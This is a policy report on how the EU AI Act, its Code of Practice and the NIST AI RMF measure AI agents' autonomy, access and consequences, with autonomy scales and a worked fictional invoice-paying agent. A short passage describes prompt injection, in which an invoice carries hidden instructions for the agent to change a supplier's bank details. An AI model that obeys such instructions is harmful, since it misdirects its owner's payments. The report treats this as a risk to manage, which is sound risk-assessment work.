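When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the threshold, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and the number of people who use it. The Commission presumes a high impact on the EU's internal market if the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union.

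Point (e) covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". This is the Act's most direct reference to what distinguishes an agent from a chatbot. Unlike other criteria in the list, such as compute and user numbers, it has no obvious unit.

It is also unclear which tools count as a model's tools. The companies that build systems usually choose which tools to connect, and the same model may answer questions in one product and pay invoices in another. The Commission could count the tools the model's provider supplies, those evaluators connect for a test, or those customers commonly add. These options could lead to quite different ratings for the same model.

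### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail about systemic risk to a voluntary code. The European Commission describes the code's Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Until a harmonised standard is available, these providers may rely on the code to show that they comply with Article 55. A provider that does not sign the code must demonstrate another adequate way of complying.

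CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

In that assessment, providers must examine not only a model's capabilities but also its propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, and its affordances, which are the things its surroundings allow it to do. If a company connects a model to a payment system and removes the approval step, the model's capabilities stay the same but its affordances grow. The code therefore covers access and autonomy, which the compute threshold cannot capture.

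The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explicitly limits the chapter to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk, and does not cover AI systems. Its principle of "contextual" risk assessment gives a model's provider a reason to consider the products that other companies might build with the model, but the provider cannot inspect each product's settings. It might test how the model behaves with a payment tool without knowing that a particular finance manager had set the limit at €5,000. The code could change in the next year or so, since the European Commission expects its AI Office to review it at least every two years.

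### The provisions side by side

| Provision | What it concerns | What the text requires | Unit, scale or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(1) | Autonomy | An AI system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" | None |
| Article 7(2)(c) | Data access breadth | The Commission considers the nature and amount of data | A defined set of sensitive categories, but no unit for amount |
| Article 7(2)(d) | Autonomy | The Commission considers autonomy and human override | None |
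| Article 7(2)(f) | Consequence | The Commission considers the intensity and spread of harm | None |
| Article 7(2)(i) | Consequence | The Commission considers reversibility | No scale, but harm to health, safety or rights never counts as easily reversible |
| Article 10 | Training and test data | Providers check the quality of data sets | None |
| Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Records of use | Systems record events and companies keep the logs | At least six months |
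| Article 14(3) | Autonomy | Oversight matches risk, autonomy and context | None |
| Article 14(5) | Human confirmation | People verify each remote biometric identification | Two people |
| Article 51(2) | Capability, by proxy | The law presumes high-impact capabilities | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Annex XIII(e) | Autonomy and tools of a model | The Commission considers both in designating models | None |
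| Annex XIII(f) | Reach of a model | The Commission considers impact on the internal market | 10,000 business users |
| Code of Practice | Affordances of a model | Providers examine them as sources of systemic risk | No common scale |

The numbers are for months, people, business users and training operations, which are easy to count. The rows on autonomy, tools and the amount of data have no numbers.

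### Whether the Act ignores agents

Critics often argue that the EU AI Act was not written with agents in mind. Fina notes in *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework* that it "does not explicitly mention AI agents" and covers them only through broader categories. Osmond and Jego also found no definition of agentic AI in the Act.

The first of these observations is no longer quite true. In July 2026 the European Union added Annex XIV, which contains a code, AIH 0401, for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". Authorities can use the code to record that a notified body, an outside organization that checks some high-risk systems before sale, is competent to examine agents. The code does not define an agent or make any agent high-risk, so the criticism still largely holds.

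The table shows that the Act has some ways to take autonomy and tools into account. The Commission must consider autonomy when it extends the high-risk list, providers must consider it when they design oversight, and both autonomy and tools can help to place a model in the systemic-risk class. The Act can still be criticized because none of these provisions sorts individual systems.

Osmond and Jego go further and argue that "varying levels of autonomy" is a technical mistake. In their view, a system becomes agentic when it moves from producing one output to running in a loop, in which it acts, observes the result and acts again, and this is a difference in structure, not degree. They are right that the loop matters and that the Act never refers to it. But systems that run in the same kind of loop can still differ in how often they stop for a person. The office agent still runs in a loop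 when the finance manager starts approving each payment, but it is less autonomous. A good measure would probably need to record both whether a system runs in a loop and how often it stops for a person.

They also argue that the Act does not make clear who is responsible when a company takes somebody else's model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. Article 3 partly resolves this. Under its definitions, a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if the system is only for its own use. The company that built the agent would therefore be responsible for it as a provider, but the definitions do not settle how to divide responsibility if the underlying model also contributed to the failure.

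Fina's objection to Article 9, on risk management, is harder to answer. He argues that the article assumes a defined purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses and a manageable range of harms, and that a general-purpose agent has none of these. Article 9 does require providers to keep updating their assessment and to use data from systems already on the market, so they can go beyond what they first foresaw. But they can only assess risks against some idea of normal use, and that idea will be vague for an agent that does whatever its user types. Article 9 also applies only to high-risk systems, so the provider of a finance-only office agent would not have to make this assessment.

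### Standards that could supply the missing scales

A scale of autonomy or a minimum set of log entries would most likely appear in a harmonised standard, a technical specification that EU standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission first requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, according to the European Parliament, but most were still in development in October 2026. The one already published covers quality management, which concerns how a provider organizes its own work, so it is unlikely to establish how autonomous a given agent is.

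By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points providers to the Code of Practice instead, as a comparable practical tool. But following the code does not give a provider the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard.

In the meantime, providers of high-risk systems will have to devise their own measurements. Article 17 requires them to document how they will meet any requirement that the standards don't cover. If the broadly marketed office agent reached the market in December 2027 with no standard on oversight in place, its provider would have to decide the agent's "level of autonomy" for itself, and a competitor with an identical agent could decide on a different level. Each provider would then have to choose oversight to match its chosen level and document how this satisfied Article 14.

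## The NIST framework leaves measurement to each organization

The NIST framework deliberately leaves companies to devise their own measure of autonomy. They also have to do this under the EU AI Act, but there the reason is that most of the standards are late. The AI RMF 1.0, from January 2023, has no risk classes, list of high-risk uses or scales. NIST designed it as a catalogue of outcomes to aim for and decided against "one-size-fits-all requirements". Each organization chooses how to measure its systems and how much risk to accept.

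### The case for having no fixed tiers

How much harm a system can do depends on where it is used. Suppose a car manufacturer, a bakery and a law firm all use the office agent with the same settings. A wrong payment of €5,000 would hardly affect the manufacturer, but it might force the bakery to pay its staff late. At the law firm, the agent's access to email would be a greater risk than its access to money, because one email to the wrong side could ruin a client's case. A rule that put every agent with a €5,000 limit in the same tier would probably be too strict for the manufacturer and would not address the main danger at the law firm.

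The developer can't easily correct for this because, as NIST points out, developers often don't know how customers will use a system. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer makes its assessment later than a provider does, so it can consider the actual files, payment limits and approval steps.

Fixed tiers also need cut-offs, which companies can game. If every agent that could pay €5,000 or more needed an annual audit, many companies would soon limit their agents to €4,999. A universal rule would also waste effort, because some systems may need no human oversight. NIST gives the example of models that improve video compression.

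The deployer knows the setting but may know little about the system. A bakery, for example, is unlikely to have anyone who can test a language model. According to NIST, a developer may not be open about how it measured risk, and a deployer may not realise that its own use carries risks the developer never considered.

The deployer also has an interest in a low rating, which saves it money, while other people may bear the harm. If an employer decides that its screener may wrongly reject one good applicant in twenty, the harm falls on those applicants. The framework calls for organizations to consult affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". The case for leaving measurement to the organization is therefore much stronger for the office agent's payments than for the screener.

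### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions, which contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result the organization should achieve, such as an inventory of its AI systems.

- In *Govern*, the organization sets its policies, assigns responsibilities and trains its staff.
- In *Map*, it establishes the context of a particular system, including its purpose, its users, its limits and the people it could affect. It should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.
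- In *Measure*, it tests and monitors the risks it found in Map, both before deployment and regularly afterwards.
- In *Manage*, it decides which risks to deal with first and what to do about them, which can include switching the system off.

The Govern function applies throughout. NIST expects most organizations to go on to Map and then to Measure or Manage, but they may perform the functions in any order. It also says the framework is not a checklist, and that an organization may select only some of the categories and subcategories. Two companies could therefore both truthfully say they use the framework while applying few of the same subcategories.

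The framework does not sort systems by risk, although some of its wording might suggest that it does. Map has a category called "categorization", but its examples are types of task, such as classifying, generating and recommending. GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency plans for third-party systems "deemed to be high-risk" without defining the term, so each organization decides which systems are high-risk.

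Under MAP 1.1, organizations document many things about a system, including its intended purpose, which largely determines its class under the EU AI Act. An employer can both use the framework and comply with the Act. GOVERN 1.1 covers legal requirements, so an EU employer would record there that its system for screening job applicants is high-risk.

### The subcategories on autonomy, access and consequence

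Seven subcategories bear most directly on what an assessor of agents would want to measure.

| Subcategory | What the organization should have | What the text leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3.2 | Policies that distinguish the roles of people who work with AI systems or oversee them | Which arrangements count as more autonomous |
| MAP 3.3 | A documented scope for the application | Whether the scope includes a list of permitted actions |
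| MAP 3.5 | Documented and assessed processes for human oversight | How much oversight is enough |
| MAP 5.1 | The likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified | The scale for either, and the period to count over |
| MEASURE 1.1 | Metrics for the risks from Map, starting with the most significant, and a record of what it won't or can't measure | The metrics |
| MEASURE 2.10 | A documented examination of privacy risk | Whether to count records, people or systems |
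| MEASURE 3.2 | Some consideration of how to track risks that are hard to assess or have no metric | How closely to track them, and when a risk is too uncertain to accept |

GOVERN 3.2 refers to "human-AI configurations", which NIST explains in an appendix. They can range from fully autonomous to fully manual. A system may make decisions itself, defer them to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. The screener gives an additional opinion. The office agent makes its own decisions at night. But if it paid small invoices itself and passed larger ones to the finance manager, it would fit the first two descriptions. NIST does not rank the configurations or say how to classify a mixture.

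The framework's companion Playbook gives more detail on MAP 3.5. As reproduced by myctrl.tools, it suggests that organizations identify which features of a system need human oversight. It says that in high-stakes settings, evaluating how well the oversight works before deployment is vital. But the company would still have to decide whether reading a summary each morning counts as effective oversight of the office agent.

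In the appendix, NIST also suggests that it may be useful to collect data on how often people overrule AI systems, and why. But it presents this as a subject for further research and does not make it a subcategory.

MAP 3.3 comes closest to covering authority scope. An organization is supposed to base the application's scope on the system's capability, context and category. For the office agent, "Handles supplier invoices and related correspondence" would be a reasonable entry, but it would not show an assessor whether the agent can delete files. At best, the entry records what the owners meant the agent to do. Someone would have to inspect the agent's permissions to find out what it can actually access, perhaps as part of the security evaluation in MEASURE 2.7.

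The framework has no subcategory for the breadth of a system's data access. MEASURE 2.10 covers privacy, but an agent could also do serious damage with product designs or passwords that reveal nothing private about anyone. NIST suggests giving higher initial priority to systems trained on large sets of sensitive data. The office agent can open all 120,000 of the company's files, but its model may never have been trained on them. NIST also suggests higher priority for systems whose outputs affect people directly or indirectly, so the agent would probably still qualify.

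An AI system can also create privacy risk by inferring facts that the records it opens don't state. An agent with access to someone's calendar and mailbox might work out that they are ill even if no message mentions an illness. A count of sensitive files would not capture this inference. *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that NIST revised its separate Privacy Framework in December to help organizations manage privacy risks from AI.

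The second half of MEASURE 1.1 is a strength of the framework. The organization has to document which risks it has not measured, so a reader can see which risks lack evidence. A scoring scheme usually produces a number for every system, even where the assessor is guessing. However, an organization could list its most serious risk as unmeasured and still deploy the system.

### The office agent from Map to Manage

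The finance manager's company is deciding whether the office agent should pay invoices overnight. Both the agent and the figures here are fictional. The agent would handle about 400 invoices a month, averaging €1,500 each, for a monthly total of about €600,000.

In Map, the company documents that the agent's scope is invoices from existing suppliers, up to €5,000 each, and the emails that go with them. It notes that nobody watches the agent at night and that the finance manager reads a summary in the morning. It then has to state its risk tolerance under MAP 1.5. The managers set this at no more than €5,000 a month on average in wrong payments, and no more than €40,000 in any one night. NIST tells organizations to follow any existing risk criteria in their sector or profession. Where there are none, it asks only that the tolerance be "reasonable".

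Next, the company estimates the likelihood and magnitude of harm under MAP 5.1. Thirty wrong payments of €5,000 in one night would cost €150,000, nearly four times what the company is prepared to lose. The likelihood of a wrong payment is harder to estimate because the company has never used the agent. NIST suggests several kinds of evidence, including past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. The vendor advertises an error rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean one wrong payment every two or three months. The company's own clerks get about 1 payment in 200 wrong, which would mean two a month. Until it has tested the agent, the company has to decide which rate to use in its estimate.

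For the Measure function, the company chooses the rate of wrong payments as its main metric. MEASURE 2.3 calls for tests in conditions similar to those of actual use, so the company runs the agent on 600 of last year's invoices with the payment function disconnected. The agent gets three wrong, a rate of 0.5%. If wrong payments are of average size, they would total €3,000 a month, which is within the company's tolerance.

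But three errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true error rates that fit the test result, runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%. At 1.5%, the agent would make six wrong payments a month, worth €9,000, well above the limit. If the error rate stayed at 0.5%, the company would need to test about 3,000 invoices to bring the value of wrong payments at the top of the range below €5,000 a month. NIST wants organizations to report the uncertainty of their measurements, but it does not say how large a test should be, or whether to judge the agent by the best estimate or the top of the range.

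The company also examines privacy under MEASURE 2.10. It searches the shared drive and finds 900 files with salary or health details. These files are less than 1% of those the agent can open, but they cover all 70 employees. The company can choose either the share of files or the share of employees as its measure.

The company has no useful figure for some risks. A criminal could send an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to change a supplier's bank details, an attack known as prompt injection. The company can't estimate how often this would succeed because it has no past attacks to go by. It records the risk as unmeasured, as MEASURE 1.1 requires, and decides to log every change of bank details, in line with MEASURE 3.2.

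In Manage, the company decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each risk, the four possible responses NIST lists. To mitigate the risk of a very bad night, the company caps nightly payments at €40,000, about twice what the agent would pay on an average night. It could have transferred some of the risk to an insurer, or avoided it by holding all payments until morning. It also moves the salary and health files out of the agent's reach. It accepts the uncertainty about the error rate and goes ahead on the best estimate.

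Under MANAGE 2.1, the company should also consider non-AI alternatives. Ordinary accounting software could pay the rent and other fixed bills, which would reduce the number of invoices the agent could get wrong.

Finally, MANAGE 2.4 requires a way to deactivate the agent and someone responsible for doing so. The finance manager will switch it off if it makes five wrong payments in a month. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the agent will make five wrong payments by chance in about one month out of nineteen. A lower threshold would catch a deteriorating agent sooner but cause more false alarms.

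The company chose all these numbers, from the €5,000 tolerance to the five errors that trigger a shutdown. Another company with the same agent and test results could judge by the pessimistic end of the range and refuse to deploy it, and both would have followed the framework. Still, the process leaves a record, so an auditor who thought 600 invoices were too few could challenge that decision. This would be harder if the company had only called the agent "medium risk".

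### From the Generative AI Profile to SI RMF 2.0

NIST makes the framework more specific mainly through profiles, which apply its functions and subcategories to a particular setting, application or technology. The Generative AI Profile covers systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST wrote it under an executive order from President Biden. NIST released the profile on July 26, 2024, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

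The profile gave organizations a starting list, so they did not have to identify every risk of generative AI themselves. *NIST: Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1)*, a summary by an organization that contributed comments, counts 12 key risks, including misinformation and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and more than 200 suggested actions. The profile matches these actions to parts of the framework. A company could look up actions for a chatbot that invents facts, but following them was voluntary.

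The framework then came up for revision, partly for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST notes on its website. These topics have little to do with measuring agents, but GOVERN 3.2, which covers the roles of people and AI, belongs to a category whose heading is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. To carry out the instruction, NIST must change that heading or move the subcategory.

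NIST announced the draft SI RMF 2.0 in December 2026 with an illustration that shows the same four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Organizations that have built their procedures around these functions can probably keep that structure, though the draft may change before NIST adopts it. For agents, the most useful change to the final text would be to add definitions or scales for the subcategories on oversight and scope.

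Some people want more than a revision. Fina, for example, argues that agents need their own risk management framework. An agent profile of the existing framework would be a smaller step. It could keep the four functions and add measures that matter mainly for agents, such as how many actions an agent takes between approvals.

NIST already has some material for such a profile. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) defines "SI agents" as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and autonomously carry out actions towards a specified goal. NIST is also working on security controls for agentic AI, according to *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

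### Whether organizations can compare their results

If every organization chooses its own metrics and tolerance, outsiders cannot compare the results. An insurer might receive applications from two companies that use the office agent, where one rates it "low risk" and the other rates it "high risk". The second company may have given its agent more access, tested it more thoroughly or been more cautious. The insurer cannot tell which from the ratings, and if it charges the second company more, it may be penalising the more careful customer. A regulator that wanted to inspect the riskiest agents first would have the same problem.

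The framework's method of comparison measures an organization only against its own goals. A company can write a Current Profile of how it manages AI risk now and a Target Profile of how it wants to manage it, then work on the gaps. A company with modest goals could close every gap and still manage its agents worse than a more ambitious competitor.

Money would work better as a common unit for some AI risks than for others. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced draft guidance in October on putting risks from cybersecurity, privacy, AI and other technology into comparable terms, including financial ones. The guidance is meant to help executives divide resources between different kinds of risk. A financial measure would work well for the office agent's wrong payments. But two companies could put very different prices on a leak of salary details, and it's hard to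 see what price an employer should put on the screener ranking a good applicant 1,900th.

Defenders of the framework can reply that sector profiles could supply common measures. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples of possible profiles, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. Organizations in the same sector face similar dangers and often have the same regulator, so they are more likely to agree on what to count. A hiring profile could have every employer report how often recruiters invite someone from outside the top 200 of the ranking.

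This reply is reasonable, but profiles don't have to do what it describes. NIST prescribes no template and defines a profile as based on the user's own requirements, risk tolerance and resources, so two employers could each write a hiring profile and have no measure in common. Results would be comparable only if a profile specified the unit, the test and the reporting period, and enough organizations followed it. NIST cannot compel them to, but a regulator, an insurer or a large customer could make it a condition.

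A sector profile also fits the office agent poorly, because companies in every sector pay invoices. NIST allows cross-sectoral profiles that cover a common business process, and one for accounts payable would suit the agent better. Its metrics could be the number of wrong payments per 1,000 invoices, measured on a shared set of test invoices, and the number of people whose sensitive data the agent can open.

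Organizations could use common measures without adopting common tiers. The bakery and the car manufacturer have good reasons to tolerate different losses, but these don't justify counting wrong payments differently. Both could report five errors per 1,000 invoices, and the bakery could decide that this was too many while the manufacturer accepted it. Much of the case against fixed tiers is an objection to fixed cut-offs, so it doesn't rule out standard units.

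Measurements in shared units would still need context. The same agent will make more mistakes at a company whose suppliers send photographs of crumpled receipts than at one whose suppliers send tidy electronic invoices. The higher error rate is useful for assessing the first company's risk, but it would be unfair to blame the agent's developer for the difference. Testing the agent on a shared set of invoices would distinguish its performance from the effect of each company's paperwork.

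Autonomy has no natural unit, unlike wrong payments, which are easy to count once found. Anyone writing an agent profile would therefore have to adopt an existing scale or invent one.

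## Levels of autonomy based on the role left to people

There are many scales of autonomy. Most are ordinal, meaning that they rank systems without measuring the distance between them. A level 4 agent is more autonomous than a level 2 agent, but not necessarily twice as autonomous. Many of these scales define each level by what people still have to do.

### The case for a single scale

A single level is easy to communicate. A finance manager who doesn't read permissions files can still understand that nobody will check a level 5 agent's payments before they go out. A company can write a rule such as "no agent above level 3 may handle payroll". Agreed levels would also supply the definition of "level of autonomy" that Article 14 of the EU AI Act lacks.

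Engineers have used such scales for decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1, a person does all the work before handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 7, it does the job and then reports what it did. At level 10, it decides for itself whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

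The best-known scale is the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 0, a person does all the driving. At level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions while the driver stays ready to take over. At level 4, it needs no help from a driver in those conditions, and at level 5 it needs none in any conditions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts this scale for AI agents.

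Driving also shows that a law can depend on autonomy. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, describes two British examples. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a self-driving car is not criminally liable for how it drives itself, and the manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. Under a 2018 act, insurers compensate victims promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

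This precedent applies only partly to AI agents. For liability, the levels reduce to whether the car was driving itself. The 2024 act also requires authorities to approve self-driving cars before anyone uses them on the road, and AI agents have no equivalent requirement. Because a car does only one job, lawmakers can list the controls that matter, such as steering and braking. That list would be much harder to write for an agent that answers email, pays bills and organizes folders.

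NIST once sponsored a scale of this kind for robots and unmanned vehicles, but the working group moved away from a single level. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) report that the group renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability". The framework's three axes are the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the system's independence from people. A robot lawnmower in a fenced garden and a rescue robot in a collapsed building might both work without an operator, but the rescue robot has a much harder job. A scale of independence alone would not show that difference.

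### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines five levels by the user's role. The last column of the table adds tasks the office agent could do at each level.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | Suggesting wording while the manager writes an email |
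| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over any part | Writing half of the monthly budget report |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for feedback and preferences | Reorganising a folder after asking how the manager wants it grouped |
| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off | Adding a new supplier once the manager confirms the bank details |
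| L5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the user can only read logs or switch it off | Paying invoices overnight |

L3 and L4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks questions at both. In the essay's example, an agent is writing a research report. At L3, it might ask what the user wants the report to look like, while at L4 it chooses a bullet-pointed format itself and asks the user to confirm.

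The table supports the essay's claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, since one agent with one model and one set of tools could do all five tasks. A company worried about its agent can therefore lower the agent's level of autonomy without waiting for a better model.

Under their safety policies, some AI companies test whether an agent can complete certain tasks alone, such as earning its own money, and treat success as a sign of danger. The essay points out that an agent that fails alone but succeeds after a single click of approval poses a similar risk, so a lower level of autonomy doesn't necessarily make an agent safer.

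However, some levels require abilities that an agent may lack. An L4 agent that must ask before "consequential" actions has to recognise which actions are consequential, and the essay lists this as an open problem. The developer can avoid the problem with a fixed rule, such as asking before any payment above €1,000, but nobody can write a rule for every situation. A six-level scale by the researcher Mirsky, described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), also requires this kind of judgement, since an agent reaches level 3 only if it can recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person.

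### One system at several levels

The office agent could work at all five levels in a single day, and real products also span several levels. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five user roles to 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, based on public documents and correspondence with developers. They found that a single chat product could range from L1 in ordinary conversation to between L3 and L5 in "deep research", where it searches and writes at length by itself. They warn that users of such a product may not realise when a request will lead to actions in the real world.

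Products for building business agents have different levels of autonomy during design and in operation. HubSpot's Breeze is at L1 to L3 while an employee designs an agent, but the finished agent can run at L5 when a change in a database triggers it. An assessor who looked only at the design stage would therefore underestimate how autonomously the agent can run.

The level of autonomy can also vary from tool to tool. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), developers who use coding agents can allow every use of a tool, approve each use or forbid the tool. An agent might read files freely but stop for approval before running each command. Forbidding a tool limits the agent's authority but doesn't affect how autonomously it uses the others.

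Recording a level for each important task is more informative than giving the whole agent one level. An assessor who must give a single level could choose the highest at which the agent works. This is cautious, but it gives an agent that files newsletters at L5 and asks before everything else the same rating as one that pays invoices at L5. Averaging would be worse, because it assumes that the levels are evenly spaced. The choice can also affect broader ratings, such as the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which treats L4 as medium risk and L5 as high.

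The level still depends on how the task is defined. If the screener's task is to help choose whom to interview, it is at L1, because the recruiter makes the decisions. The same screener is close to L5 if its task is to rank 2,000 applications, because nobody takes part in the ranking. Both descriptions are accurate, and a provider that wanted a low rating would describe the broader task, so an assessor should define the task before asking for the level.

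### Assigning a level from evidence

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an "assisted evaluation" that sets an agent's level by how much help it needs to complete a set of tasks. Testers first give the agent the tasks without any help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at L5. If not, they repeat the tasks with someone who can approve or reject its actions, then with someone who also gives feedback, and so on until it reaches that rate.

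This test seems to conflict with the essay's claim that autonomy is separate from capability. If the office agent got too many invoices wrong in the test, it would rate below L5, even though it pays real invoices every night without supervision. The result would also depend on the pass mark, so the same agent might rate L5 with a pass mark of 90% and L3 with one of 99%. The test measures how much help an agent needs, whereas the five roles describe how much it gets. It would help a company to know both, because an agent that needs an approver but works without one is probably unsafe.

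The essay also proposes autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of its agent and evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The body would run its own tests and certify a maximum level for that combination of model, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool. If customers could turn off approval steps, as with the office agent, the certificate would have to cover the most permissive setting.

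Testing an agent takes time and can do damage if it makes a mistake in a live system. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to rate agents without running them, by inspecting the orchestration code that controls how messages pass between models, tools and people. The agents they rated were all built with AutoGen, an open-source framework.

The method has five attributes, each with three levels. Actions and environment make up an agent's impact, and the other three its oversight. The researchers scored ten applications: AutoGen Studio, Composio, Sibyl System, Dream Team, GraphRag_Ollama, AutoTx, Letta, h2oGPT, Langflow and GPT-Academic. The last column shows how many applications they put at the low, middle and high levels.

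| Attribute | Low autonomy | Middle | High autonomy | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Runs in a container, which shields the computer it runs on | Can reach both the internet and that computer | 1, 2, 7 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on the number of exchanges | No limit | 2, 5, 3 |
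| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 |

Assessors can read much of this from a few settings. AutoGen's human input setting has three values, "always", "terminate" and "never", which correspond to the three levels in the fourth row. Seven of the ten applications never consulted the user. The sample was small and came from open-source software for developers, so it gives little idea of how common this is among agents in general.

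The results also show why it is hard to reduce autonomy to one level. GPT-Academic always consults its user but can run any code, with access to the internet and the local computer. AutoTx never consults its user but has only specific tools and runs in a container. AutoTx is more autonomous in the sense of acting without people, but GPT-Academic could do more damage. Cihon and colleagues count both kinds of attribute as autonomy. In this report's terms, actions and environment belong mainly to authority and access, while orchestration and human involvement come closest to autonomy.

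Three researchers scored each application. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human involvement, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. The scores were least reliable for actions, meaning what an agent can do, because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen.

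Code inspection can also miss how human involvement works in practice. An AutoGen agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, but it can continue after a delay if the developer has configured an automatic reply. In another design, one agent talks to the user while a team of others works without human input. An inspector who only checked for a human in the loop would find one in both cases. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on what the agent needs approval for.

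Other relevant facts aren't in the code. The office agent's code might require approval above a certain amount, but each customer chooses the amount. An assessor would need the customer's settings to find out whether the agent asks for approval above €100 or never asks. Inspecting the code is most useful as a check before anyone runs the agent, and for comparing many open-source agents at low cost.

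### Liability that depends on the level

Interface proposes that courts use autonomy levels in tort cases where an agent harms someone. Tort law lets an injured person claim compensation without having a contract with whoever caused the harm. Courts often ask whether the defendant took reasonable care. Interface argues that the answer should depend on how much control each party had, so liability should move from the user to the developer as autonomy rises.

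The scheme has five levels. Users remain largely liable at levels 1 and 2, and developers bear more of the liability at level 5. The brief is inconsistent about level 3. In its summary, responsibility begins to shift at that level, but the main text treats users as in charge up to level 3 and moves liability away from them at levels 4 and 5. For level 5, and possibly level 4, the brief also considers strict liability, under which a defendant has to pay even if it was careful.

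One argument for the scheme is that it would give developers a reason to build better controls. If an agent that pays bills without human approval exposed its developer to larger claims, the developer might add an approval step. This would help victims only if the approvals worked. Interface also acknowledges that heavier liability could discourage smaller companies from offering new agents.

The scheme is harder to apply when the user chooses the level. Suppose the finance manager turns off the approval step for outgoing email, and the office agent sends all 70 employees' salaries to a supplier. If less control always meant less liability, the company would owe its employees less because it had given up control. Interface recognises this as a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else bears the consequences, and it wants users to remain responsible for careless decisions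 to deploy an agent. A court could go further and consider who chose the level. The developer would then be more responsible for an agent built without an approval step than for one whose approval step the customer turned off.

Interface's levels also combine control (who decides when and how the agent acts) with how general the agent's tasks are and which tools and environments it can reach. A court that wanted to know only whether the user could have stopped the email would have to separate control from the other factors.

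### One scale or several dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate such properties separately, giving each system a profile with ratings for autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that was connected to tools, both get a 3 for autonomy, but their efficacy ratings differ. AlphaGo gets a 1 because it can affect only the game, while Claude gets a 3 because it can also operate other software.

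Their efficacy rating still combines how large an effect the system can have with where it has it, so a small effect in the physical world gets the same rating, 3, as a medium effect through human intermediaries. The environment can be simulated, physical or "mediated", which means people have to turn the system's output into real effects. The office agent's payments don't fit any of these categories, because the money is real, no person has to act and the agent touches no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the ratings as initial guidance and expect them to need refinement.

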